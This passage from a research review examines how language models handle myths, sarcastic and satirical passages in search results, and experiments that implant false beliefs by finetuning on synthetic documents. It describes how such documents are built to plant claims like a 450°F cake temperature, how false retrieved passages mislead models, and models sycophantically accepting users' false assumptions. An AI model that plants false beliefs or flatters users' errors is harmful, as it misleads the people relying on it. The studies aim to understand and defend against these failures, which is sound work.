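Style explains part of this. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier only six features of each answer, such as its length, hedging and number of negations, and it was right 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most, and *Judging by the Cover* reports on its project web page that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

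As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, "no" is often the right response to a question about a misconception. But a model that had learned only to deny whatever a question suggests would also score well. To see what a model learns from TruthfulQA's answer pairs, the researchers had a language model generate new questions, which they checked by hand. In these questions, the false answers were hedged and negative, and the true answers were plain assertions. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained as a classifier on the TruthfulQA pairs, got only 27% of the new questions right, far worse than guessing. After training on 476 pairs chosen to reduce the stylistic differences, it got 45% right.

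Chandak and colleagues point out that none of this proves ordinary models use such shortcuts when they can see the question. The 14 open models also rank in nearly the same order on the 476 pairs as on the full set, so style probably doesn't decide which models do best, though it could still raise all their scores.

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. The benchmark's creators add that developers may have targeted TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, in post-training. Such training could genuinely correct the myths in the benchmark, but a high score would then be weak evidence of how a model handles other myths.

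Recent scores are also hard to interpret. On one public leaderboard, the top TruthfulQA score in May 2026 was 66.9%, slightly below the six-feature classifier's score. It came from a model with only 8 billion parameters, so the leaderboard isn't a guide to the strongest systems. *TriEval* (2026) tested four models on 30 questions. Three open models scored 40%, 63% and 83%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations instead of the single letter the marking software required. With so few questions, the 63% score has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

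Letting models write their own answers avoids both the giveaways and the problem with letters, and people no longer have to mark every answer. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that ratings by a language model agreed with human judgments more closely than multiple-choice scores did.

### Fifty psychology myths

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) takes its items from a 2009 book that debunks 50 popular beliefs about psychology. Some are causal claims that could affect a plan, such as that playing classical music to infants makes them more intelligent, or that a positive attitude helps stave off cancer. Others, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality, are less about the effects of an action.

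The researchers asked four models to answer "True" or "False" to each myth and then explain. They presented each myth in three ways: on its own, after "I'm very sceptical of", and after "I truly believe". When the myths appeared on their own, the models endorsed between 8% and 24% of them. The comparison figures for humans, from a 2024 study of psychology students, were 63% and 51%. An earlier study of 829 people found 43%, still well above the highest rate for any model.

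Models generally endorsed the fewest myths when the user sounded sceptical and the most when the user expressed belief.

Koopman and Zuccon also tested retrieval by giving each model one passage that a keyword search had found in a general collection of web text. Models then usually endorsed fewer myths, and the user's attitude had less effect. Llama 4's endorsement rate fell from 8% to zero, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%. The researchers then replaced the web passage with one that a language model had written, either to explain why the claim was a myth or to argue that it was true. The table shows the share of myths each model endorsed.

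| Model | Myth alone | With a passage against it | With a passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |

Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models contained the knowledge to refute the myths but needed the right prompt to produce it. The last column also suggests that the same kind of model can write a persuasive case for a myth, and that three of the four models often accepted such a case. However, the prompt asked for an answer "given the following information", so some models may just have been following that instruction. The result resembles the glue-on-pizza example, where one page outweighed everything about food in the model's training data.

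A weakness of the comparison with people is that every item is supposed to be false, so a model that answered "False" to everything would have scored perfectly. A passage explaining why a claim is a myth might have led a model to reject a true claim just as easily. Some items are also debatable. For example, the list counts the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people as a myth.

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, reached the opposite conclusion, that models make more errors than people. They gave 28 statements about autism, 18 of them myths, to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. But they scored the two groups differently. A person made an error only by agreeing with a myth or failing to agree with a fact, while each model received a percentage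 for its degree of agreement, so a model could be scored as partly wrong for disagreeing only weakly with a myth. The human error rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own results for each statement, which imply a rate of about 24%. These problems make the study too unreliable to outweigh the one on psychology myths, though models may still do worse on autism.

### Knowing what is true and knowing what someone thinks

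A larger test mixes true and false statements, so a model can't score well by habitually denying them. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions built from 1,000 statements, half of them true. They made most of the false statements by slightly editing sourced facts, so few are popular myths. The final version of the study, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), GPT-4o and models released after it correctly judged an average of 91.1% of the true statements and 91.5% of the false ones when asked whether each was true. Older models averaged 84.8% and 71.5%, so they accepted false statements much too often.

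KaBLE's main finding is that language models often fail to acknowledge that a user holds a false belief. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Do I believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not it does. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, while DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models had little trouble when the believer was someone else, such as "Mary".

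An agent helping someone with a wet phone should know that rice doesn't help, and also that the owner thinks it does. Otherwise, the owner may take the phone back and put it in rice. In KaBLE, the models' errors were to correct the user when they should have reported what the user had said, so these errors are not signs of gullibility.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, investigated why, using ten open models. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the traces mainly checked whether the claim was true, although the question didn't ask for this. On false claims, those traces led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other traces. When the researchers told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims introduced by phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" rose from 48% to 81%,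 so most of the failures came from answering the wrong question. A false statement that is central to a question seems to trigger fact-checking even when it doesn't help.

### When nobody names the myth

It is risky to infer from a good quiz score that a model plans well. Web pages that ask whether people use only 10% of their brains usually explain that they don't, but a page of study tips may rely on the same myth without stating it. A model that predicts both kinds of page well could debunk the myth when asked about it and follow it when asked for study tips. Naming a myth prompts a model to reject it, and every question set described so far either names the myth or asks directly about its subject.

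In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (2025), Richter, Spitzer and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to judge statements about the brain and learning, then gave them practical requests from teachers that assumed the same claims were true. These requests brought the test closer to the situation an assistant actually faces. One statement was that people learn better when information comes in their preferred style, such as pictures or sound. Research has repeatedly found no such benefit, though 93% of British teachers accepted the claim in an earlier survey. The matching request was for "teaching resource ideas for my visual learners".

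The models did better than people on the bare statements but struggled to point out the same errors in the requests. Telling them to base their answers on scientific evidence made little difference, but they flagged the myths considerably more often when told to correct unsupported assumptions. They therefore had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a similar pattern in medicine, where models went along with illogical requests despite having the information to challenge them.

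These results are compatible with those from KaBLE, where models readily fact-checked false claims. KaBLE's questions were about the false claims themselves, whereas the teachers mentioned false claims in passing while asking for something else. Models may be more likely to check a claim when it is the topic of the question.

However, going along with a teacher's assumption isn't the same as planning on a false belief. The teacher supplied the myth, and the model may have deferred out of a trained habit of agreeing with users. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) has the same limitation because its patient questions contain mistaken assumptions, such as that a hepatitis B vaccine can help someone recover from liver cancer, when it only helps prevent the disease. These questions are a good test of whether a model will correct a patient, but a test of the model's own causal beliefs has to leave the myth out,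 so that the myth appears in the plan only if the model adds it.

One item on Koopman and Zuccon's list is the belief that you should stick with your first hunch if you are unsure of an answer in a test. A direct question about it would be, "If I'm unsure of an answer in a test, is it best to stick with my first hunch?" A planning request to test the same belief might be, "My exam has 60 multiple-choice questions in 90 minutes, and I usually finish 20 minutes early. Write me a timetable for the whole exam."

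The request doesn't mention hunches or second thoughts, but the model still has to plan the last 20 minutes. A model that relied on the myth might schedule a check for blanks and otherwise have the student leave the answers alone, while one that rejected it would schedule a return to the doubtful questions. Some advice, such as changing an answer only for a good reason, would fit either view, so one timetable would be weak evidence, and a proper test would need many matched items.

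A quiz can make a model look worse than its plans would, as well as better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, perhaps because the question sounded like a request for the superstition. If asked to plan the clean-up, it might well have suggested thick gloves and a dustpan without mentioning bad luck. Lin and colleagues warned in 2021 that TruthfulQA might overestimate or underestimate how truthful a model is in real use.

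## Recognising sarcasm and satire, and reading them as evidence

Question sets present each claim on its own, but claims on the web come with a tone that changes what they are evidence for. For example, a forum user might write, "Sure, put it in rice. Worked wonders for my last three phones, may they rest in peace." Taken literally, the post is a testimonial for rice, but if it is sarcastic, it means that the three phones died. A satirical story about a phone maker recalling its rice gives no evidence about how to dry a phone. A model that finds such text in a search has to recognize the tone and then adjust how much it relies on the words, but most tests cover only the first step.

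### Spotting sarcasm

In the usual test, a model reads a short text and labels it sarcastic or not sarcastic. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, can mislead when sarcasm is rare. If one text in eight is sarcastic, a model that never finds any sarcasm is still right seven times in eight. Researchers therefore report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts the model called sarcastic that really were) with recall (the share of the sarcastic texts that it caught):

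F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT, Claude 3 Haiku and eight smaller open models detect sarcasm, using six existing datasets. In one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 labelled nearly every test text sarcastic, although only about one in eight was. It therefore found all the sarcastic texts (100% recall), but only 12.8% of the texts it labelled sarcastic were sarcastic (its precision). Its F1 score was 22.7 out of 100, slightly below the score for random guessing.

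GPT-4 Turbo did best of the eleven models. With two labeled examples in its prompt, it averaged 69.7 on three of the datasets, slightly below RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, which averaged 71.3. RoBERTa had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on labeled texts from each dataset, so it could learn how that dataset tended to be labeled.

Identifying the type of sarcasm in a line is harder. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) sorted sarcastic lines from a collection of 690 dialogue excerpts into seven types, such as polite, raging and deadpan. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 did best, with an F1 score of 37 out of 100, averaged so that rare types counted as much as common ones. A trained person who labeled the lines independently scored 67.

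Deadpan lines are the closest of these types to satire because the speaker keeps a straight face. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned step by step, it identified 33% of the deadpan lines and 91% of the lines that weren't sarcastic. Telling it to compare the emotion in the line with the emotion in the surrounding conversation raised the first figure to 50% but lowered the second to 66%, so it found more sarcasm partly because it labelled more lines sarcastic in general.

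Recognition also depends on the language. Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, took headlines from The Onion and from HuffPost, a real news site, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn them into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They then asked four open models, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, which headlines were sarcastic. Without examples, Phi-4 did best, with 69% correct in English and 60% in Hinglish, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 fell from 67% in English to just under 50% in Hinglish. DistilBERT, an older and smaller model, reached 84% in Hinglish after training on about 19,000 English headlines and then 2,342 Hinglish ones.

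The newest models in these three studies date from the first half of 2025. More capable ones have been released since, so the scores are best read as showing where older systems did poorly.

### Trouble with the labels

Several datasets in *SarcasmBench* began with tweets that their writers had tagged #sarcasm or #irony. These labels are easy to collect but unreliable. Zhang and colleagues discarded 7,804 of the 51,189 tweets in one of these datasets as noise. Tagged tweets may also be unusual, since a writer who adds the tag presumably expects some readers to miss the joke.

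Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.2 on that hashtag set and only 39.8 on a set whose writers had labeled their own texts. Sarcasm is rarer in the self-labeled set, which could produce a gap of this size by itself, so the gap doesn't establish that hashtags mark easier cases. With two examples, GPT-4 Turbo's results on the self-labeled set work out to 34 of the 38 sarcastic texts caught and 58 of the 261 others wrongly flagged, for an F1 score of 52.3. If 45% of the texts had been sarcastic, as in the hashtag set, the same rates of hits and false alarms would have given a score of about 83.

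On the open web, most of the posts that this detector flagged would probably be sincere. If one post in a hundred were sarcastic, only about 4% of the flagged posts would be, so an agent that ignored every flagged post would mostly be discarding sincere advice.

Majumder and Sen's labels depend on the publisher, so every Onion headline counts as sarcastic, although satire often doesn't involve saying the opposite of what one means. A model trained on thousands of these headlines might learn the house styles of two websites instead of what makes a headline a joke, which would be little help in recognising an April Fools' story on a local news site. The translations also add some noise. Two people checked a sample of 350 and found 15% unsatisfactory, so some of the headlines may no longer work as jokes in Hinglish.

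Text alone often doesn't show whether a remark is sarcastic. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Yeah, right", which can express agreement or dismissal depending on context and intonation. The models in *Sarc7* read transcripts of spoken scenes, which omit intonation. In one scene, a character who suspects a friend of lying brings up a walk down Liars' Lane, which he explains is "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" The official label is "not sarcastic", but every model classified the line as obnoxious sarcasm. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the models' insensitivity to a playful mood, but some human readers would interpret the line as the models did.

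A passage that a search system gives to a model may have lost even more context, such as the site's name, the date and the comment it replied to. A fair test of an agent would therefore use passages as the agent receives them.

### Sarcastic passages in search results

Recognising sarcasm helps an agent only if it changes what the agent concludes. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, tested whether it does in a retrieval-based question-answering system. They started with a standard set of questions and the Wikipedia passages a search program had found for each. Five language models rewrote the passages in a subtly sarcastic tone. Some rewrites kept the facts. For others, a model first changed the facts, including the answer if the passage contained it, and then added the sarcasm.

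Four models then answered the questions with ten passages to read. The table shows the percentage they got right with ordinary passages and an ordinary prompt, and the change in percentage points with the other passages. For the third column of figures, the researchers placed false sarcastic passages directly before correct ones and made some of the irrelevant passages sarcastic. For the last column, they added the false passages to the whole collection and let the search program choose from it.

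| Model | Correct with ordinary passages | Change when all were sarcastic but accurate | Change with false sarcastic passages placed by hand | Change with false sarcastic passages found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | −0.2 | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9% | −2.0 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 0 | −5.9 | −5.0 |
| Mistral Large | 46.4% | +0.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 |

Sarcasm alone had little effect on accuracy. Llama 2 70B lost two points when all the passages were sarcastic but accurate, and the other three models changed by less than one. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points when some of the sarcastic passages were false. These models could evidently extract facts from a sarcastic passage, but they did not reliably treat the sarcasm as a reason to doubt the passage.

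The table can't show whether the sarcasm reduced the models' trust, because none of the researchers' four conditions used the same false passages in a neutral tone. The researchers did produce such passages as an intermediate step.

The experiment also tests a different skill from the one needed to read the post about three dead phones. The prompt used to rewrite the passages was meant to change their wording but keep their underlying meaning. If a passage falsely gave the year of a treaty as 1820, its sarcastic version was still supposed to convey 1820, so a reader who understood the sarcasm perfectly would come away with the wrong year. To answer correctly, a model had to take the mocking tone as a sign that the writer was unreliable. That inference is cruder than understanding the sarcasm, and it is often wrong because many sarcastic people have their facts right.

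The order of the passages had a clearer effect. Llama 2 7B answered 41.4% of the questions correctly when the false passage came just before the correct one, and 45.5% when it came just after, which is almost the same as its score on ordinary passages. Reichman and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models give more weight to what comes early in their input. Whether a joke misleads a model could therefore depend on whether a search engine ranks it just above or just below the serious answer.

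Sarcastic passages were also overrepresented in the top search results. They made up 4.5% of the collection but 9.7% to 16.2% of the top results, depending on which of three search programs the researchers used. Serious rewrites would probably have been overrepresented too, because the added passages were rewritten from ones that had already ranked highly for the same questions, whereas most of Wikipedia was irrelevant. The figures therefore don't show that sarcasm itself raises a passage's ranking.

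Many of the sarcastic passages replaced other wrong results. The share of questions with a correct passage ranked first fell by 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points.

### One false claim in eight styles

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a joke with a serious version of the same claim. For each of 1,142 questions, Llama 3.3 wrote a plain false statement that pointed toward a wrong answer. It then rewrote the statement as clickbait, a hoax, a rumor, satire, propaganda, slanted framing and a conspiracy theory, and once more with no instructions about style. The resulting collection, MINT, includes factual questions, questions about whether an action is ethical, and sentence puzzles with a missing word.

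Three open models, Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, answered the questions with and without a passage, which the prompt introduced as "extra information". A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Meaningless filler, true passages about other subjects and false passages about other questions usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points. The drop therefore came mainly from the false content rather than from the added text.

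Style mattered much less than whether the passage was true. For each of eight styles, Becker and colleagues divided the odds of a wrong answer after a passage in that style by the odds after the plain false statement. These odds ratios ranged from 0.67 to 1.28, where 1 means that the style made no difference. If the plain statement produced errors half the time, the least harmful style would produce them 40% of the time and the most harmful 56%. Such differences aren't trivial, but switching from a true passage to a false one lowered the models' accuracy by 20 to 44 points.

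The satire in MINT is much milder than The Onion's, so this result may not show that models believe satire about as readily as a sober report. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, and the plain false statement concerns confusion with a neighboring country's code, 856. In the satirical version, sources close to the Vietnamese tourism board reveal that the country with code 855 is notorious for spicy food and soap operas. This is mildly silly, but it contains nothing that a reader could reject as absurd, and it doesn't name a wrong country.

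The way the researchers made the passages explains some of this. They asked Llama 3.3 for misinformation that would mislead someone, but they also described satire to it as a form that isn't meant to deceive, so the instructions conflicted. People who checked a sample of passages in all the styles judged that 79% matched the intended style, but they often disagreed with each other.

Real satire usually starts from a premise that informed readers will reject, such as that people should eat rocks every day. MINT's passages start from a false statement that Llama 3.3 was told to make believable. The prompt then calls the passage information, which makes it seem reliable. A person might also take a joke seriously if an examiner introduced it with the words "you have this extra information".

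Rewriting also changed how strongly the passages supported the wrong answer. Two other language models checked whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. For the factual questions, 47% of the satirical passages did both, compared with 28% of the plain statements. No style raised the odds of an error by more than 28%, although satire might have been expected to do noticeably more harm given this difference. Perhaps the models discounted the humorous tone a little, but the stronger content of the satirical passages hid the effect.

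### Hospital notes and social media posts

A large medical study, published by Omar, Sorin and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health in early 2026, found that the kind of document had a much bigger effect. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, they analyzed 3.4 million prompts across 20 models, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved. They inserted one invented recommendation into each real discharge note. In an example reported in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the recommendation for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus was to "drink cold milk".

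Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false claims more often in the discharge notes than in the social media posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that the way a claim is written affects these models more than its correctness.

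The comparison between notes and posts is not enough to establish that, because the claims differed as well as the style. People debunk health myths that circulate on social media, so the rebuttals were probably in a model's training data. Nobody had debunked the recommendations in the discharge notes, because the researchers had just invented them, so a model would have had to reason about the patient's condition to object to the cold milk. The false line also appeared in an otherwise genuine document, the rest of which was presumably sound.

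*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* also reports that framing a false claim with a bad argument usually made the models less likely to accept it. Two kinds of argument had the opposite effect overall: the appeal to authority, in which a claim rests on the word of an expert, and the slippery slope, which warns that one small step will lead to disaster. With some exceptions, larger models were less likely to accept false claims.

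The study of 20 models and MINT don't really contradict each other. Becker and colleagues kept the false claim roughly constant and varied the tone, presenting every passage with the same introduction and no named source. Omar and colleagues compared documents that differ in who appears to have written them. If a model has learned to track authors, as in the optimistic argument about prediction, its responses should depend heavily on whether the writer is a hospital doctor or a stranger on a forum, and less on whether an anonymous passage sounds like a rumor or like propaganda.

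The model's prior knowledge may also matter. MINT's sentence puzzles concern invented situations, such as a trophy that won't fit into a suitcase. General knowledge can't show that an added detail about the trophy is false, so the model has little basis for ignoring it, whatever its tone. With medical claims, the model often has enough knowledge to dispute them, so a reassuring format can determine whether it checks a claim or accepts it.

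For the wet phone, this suggests that a forum joke about rice is less dangerous than a repair shop's neatly formatted care sheet that recommends rice. The sheet would look like an expert wrote it, and the rest of its advice might well be good. The sponge tests in the first section would still be evidence against using rice, but nothing would prompt a model that relied on the format to look for them.

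### Warnings at reading time

If a model doesn't discount doubtful passages unprompted, its developers can tell it to. Reichman and colleagues added an instruction to consider each passage's intent and connotation, along with a tag marking the passage as sarcastic or not. They report gains for both Llama 2 models, but their results table shows gains only for the smaller one. Llama 2 7B improved by 1.5 to 6.8 points across all four conditions, while Llama 2 70B got worse in all four, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The two Mistral models changed by at most slightly more than a point.

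The researchers also tested the instruction and the tags separately on Llama 2 7B. When false passages stood before correct ones, the instruction alone raised accuracy from 41.4% to 45.8%. But it also raised accuracy from 45.6% to 49.2% on the ordinary Wikipedia passages, which contained no sarcasm, so most of its benefit may have come from more careful reading in general. The tags alone made no difference on ordinary passages but added 2.4 percentage points when there were false sarcastic ones, as one would expect if the model took a "sarcastic" tag as a reason for doubt.

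A small classifier trained on Reddit comments produced the tags and was right about 97% of the time on these passages. Detection scores for human sarcasm are far lower, which suggests that machine-written sarcasm is unusually easy to recognize. Tags on real forum posts would contain more mistakes, including sincere advice tagged as sarcasm.

Another approach is to rewrite sarcastic passages in neutral language before the model reads them. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Reading with Intent*, trained a separate model to do this. When the sarcastic passages were accurate, rewriting them raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across two Llama 2 and two Qwen2 models, with most of the gain coming from the Llama models. When false sarcastic passages were also included, rewriting changed average accuracy by less than half a point.

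These averages offer indirect evidence about whether models use tone as a warning. If sarcasm had helped the models avoid false passages, removing it should have made them rely on those passages more, but on average it didn't. But when false passages came before correct ones, removing the sarcasm lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 3.1 points and raised Llama 2 70B's by 4.5. The smaller model may have been making some use of the sarcasm.

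Rewriting satire in neutral language would be a poor way to handle it. A plain summary of The Onion's article about eating rocks would keep the bad advice and remove the best clue that the article was a joke.

Becker and colleagues tested a more general warning, a single sentence in the instructions telling the models that any extra information might be unreliable and that they should check it against their own knowledge and the task. In each test, three copies of a model debated a question and then either voted or adopted the last speaker's answer. When all three copies were given the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points with voting and up to 28 with the last speaker deciding. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy.

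That is a good result for a one-sentence warning, although the debates used only plain false statements, and satire might respond differently. The way a system delivers a warning also seems to matter. In another version, an additional agent listed the discussion's unsupported claims just before the vote, after the debaters had already stated their answers. This never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on ethical questions for two of the three models.

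Telling a model to consult its own knowledge works only where that knowledge is correct. It should help against an invented medical recommendation or a joke about glue, which conflict with most of the model's training data. It is much less likely to help against a popular misconception. If a model had absorbed the rice story in training, checking a page that recommends rice against its own knowledge could make it more confident in ordering the rice.

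## Training experiments that implant false beliefs

An implanted belief is one that experimenters put into a model through training, editing or prompting. Few people know which pages developers trained a model on, so it is hard to tell how the model came to hold a particular belief. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing false claims and generating the training documents themselves. They could then compare each trained model with its original version and see whether it merely repeated the new claim or also relied on it in practical work.

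One of their 24 claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Like the rice story, it is practical household advice, and an agent that followed it would often burn cakes.

### Forty thousand documents about one claim

The main method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model further on machine-written documents, written as if a chosen claim were true. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. The description gives background, reasons and consequences, and answers questions that the claim alone would leave open. For example, if the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, one such question is whether a year is still the same length.

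A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them in full, and critiques and revises them. For each claim, this process produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each and cost roughly $80.

The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic one. The tag was part of the model's input, but the model was not trained to produce it. Without these two precautions, the model tended to bring up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then trained the model on this mix in the same way as in pretraining. Most experiments started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, and each copy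 was trained on a single false claim.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers used the most effective set. For mechanistic editing, they used a program that finds where a network links a subject to an attribute and overwrites the link, so that the model associates "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with 450°F.

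They divided the claims into four classes by how plausible each would seem to the model beforehand.

| Class | Claims | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony sometimes break the sound barrier |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training text ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
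| Event after it ends | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake claim is in the egregious class, perhaps because the full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The classes are only a rough guide to success. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in a two-way choice was a better predictor, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

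### Oven code, bakery safety and repair bills

The first tests checked whether the models used a claim when nobody asked about it. For the cake claim, one task was to write code for a smart oven. The program needs a baking temperature, so a model that relied on the false claim would set it to 450°F. A second task asked about a consequence of the claim without mentioning the claim itself, such as what heat safety rules a commercial bakery should have. The third asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The claim is less directly relevant there. Hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, which would raise the budget.

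Claude 4 Sonnet compared each answer with descriptions of the true and false worlds and judged which world it fitted. The researchers left out answers that could fit either, so their results cover only answers that revealed a belief.

Both prompting and synthetic documents led models to use the false claims in all three kinds of test, though models used egregious claims less in the practical tasks. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. The result for synthetic documents is more informative about myths, because those models had read articles and textbook passages but had not been trained to apply the claim to a task. The beliefs also carried over from English documents to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The claims about recent events are weaker evidence, because the model often chose the false version even without this training. The researchers had picked surprising real events,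 so the false versions seemed more likely.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has used an implanted belief, as the published answers for another claim show. The claim is that traders unconsciously favor prices related by Fibonacci ratios, an effect supposedly discovered by a Dr. Elena Marconi. When asked to repair a trading program, the finetuned model cited Marconi and wrote code for the invented effect. But the request had already mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The mechanically edited model, which had not absorbed the claim, also calculated Fibonacci levels, probably because many real traders use them. The invented names and details are therefore better evidence of the implanted belief than the ratios.

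In the estimation test, the same finetuned model estimated the tuition revenue of courses combining psychology and finance. It used the Fibonacci effect to explain why the courses were popular, then multiplied 14 programs by 68 students and $64,350 in fees. The false claim may not have influenced those numbers. Such an answer can count as evidence of belief even if the belief didn't change the result. Code that controls an oven is a clearer test because the false claim would change a number the oven uses.

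### Arguing with the model

The next tests challenged the implanted beliefs. In one, the instructions told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, it had to find the errors in a passage that supported the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Models finetuned on documents mostly kept their implanted beliefs, while prompted models often dropped theirs. For example, after the warning about false training, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had defeated the abortion amendment, but the finetuned model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. A prompted model can evidently act on a false claim while retaining the correct information, as may have happened with the glue on pizza.

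Slocum and colleagues also checked whether their finetuned models were only pretending to believe the false claims. They told a model without this finetuning to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it and the finetuned models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model was much less likely to give the false answer, at least for subtle claims and for events dated before its training data ended.

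Prompting a model to reason longer or more critically didn't consistently weaken implanted beliefs either. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, after implanting six claims, including the one about cakes. They varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Models switched between the false and true claims in at most 10% of their reasoning traces. In one trace, the model cited the correct temperature for cakes, 350°F, as common advice, considered both that and 450°F, and chose 450°F as best.

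One possible explanation is that training for reasoning seldom rewards a model for questioning what it firmly believes, though future training might. In several model families, larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones.

Egregious beliefs were less robust. The model that had learned a cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. Models also tended to reject egregious claims when they could compare full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Repeating an egregious claim in a finetuned model's instructions weakened its belief in that claim, while repeating some of the more plausible claims slightly strengthened belief in them. Stating an egregious claim openly may prompt the model to check it.

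In the gravity example, the model rejected the false law when questioned about it but relied on it in its work. The model had learned this law in training, unlike the myths, which were in the teachers' requests.

A simulated web search that returned a detailed, true account weakened the implanted beliefs substantially, and more than any other challenge, including general instructions to be critical. However, when the search returned a detailed false account, the model without the implanted beliefs moved toward the false claim about as strongly. Models seem to give great weight to search results, whether true or false. If an agent had learned in training that rice dries phones, its plan might therefore depend on whether it searched and which page came up.

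### What the documents needed to do

Earlier work on implicit meta-learning suggested that models might learn more from sources that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. None of these changes clearly affected how strongly the models believed the claims. A fourth version replaced technical terms with everyday language, which reduced belief on some tests. However, this rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the plain language may not have been the cause.

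The documents' content mattered more. In another experiment, the researchers started with documents that contradicted the intended story, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each raised belief substantially. Making the documents look more realistic raised it much less.

This suggests that a model could learn a popular myth from many pages that clearly repeat the same advice, even if most of the people who wrote them have no expertise. An expert's correction might help mainly because it contradicts those pages, not because an expert wrote it. The experiment varied who appeared to be speaking, but every version of the documents presented its claim seriously, so the results don't show whether models learn less from jokes or fiction.

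A separate experiment addressed that question more closely by starting each document with a warning that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. Longer warnings identified the false parts, and another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy, but during training it either didn't apply this ability or learned the claims anyway.

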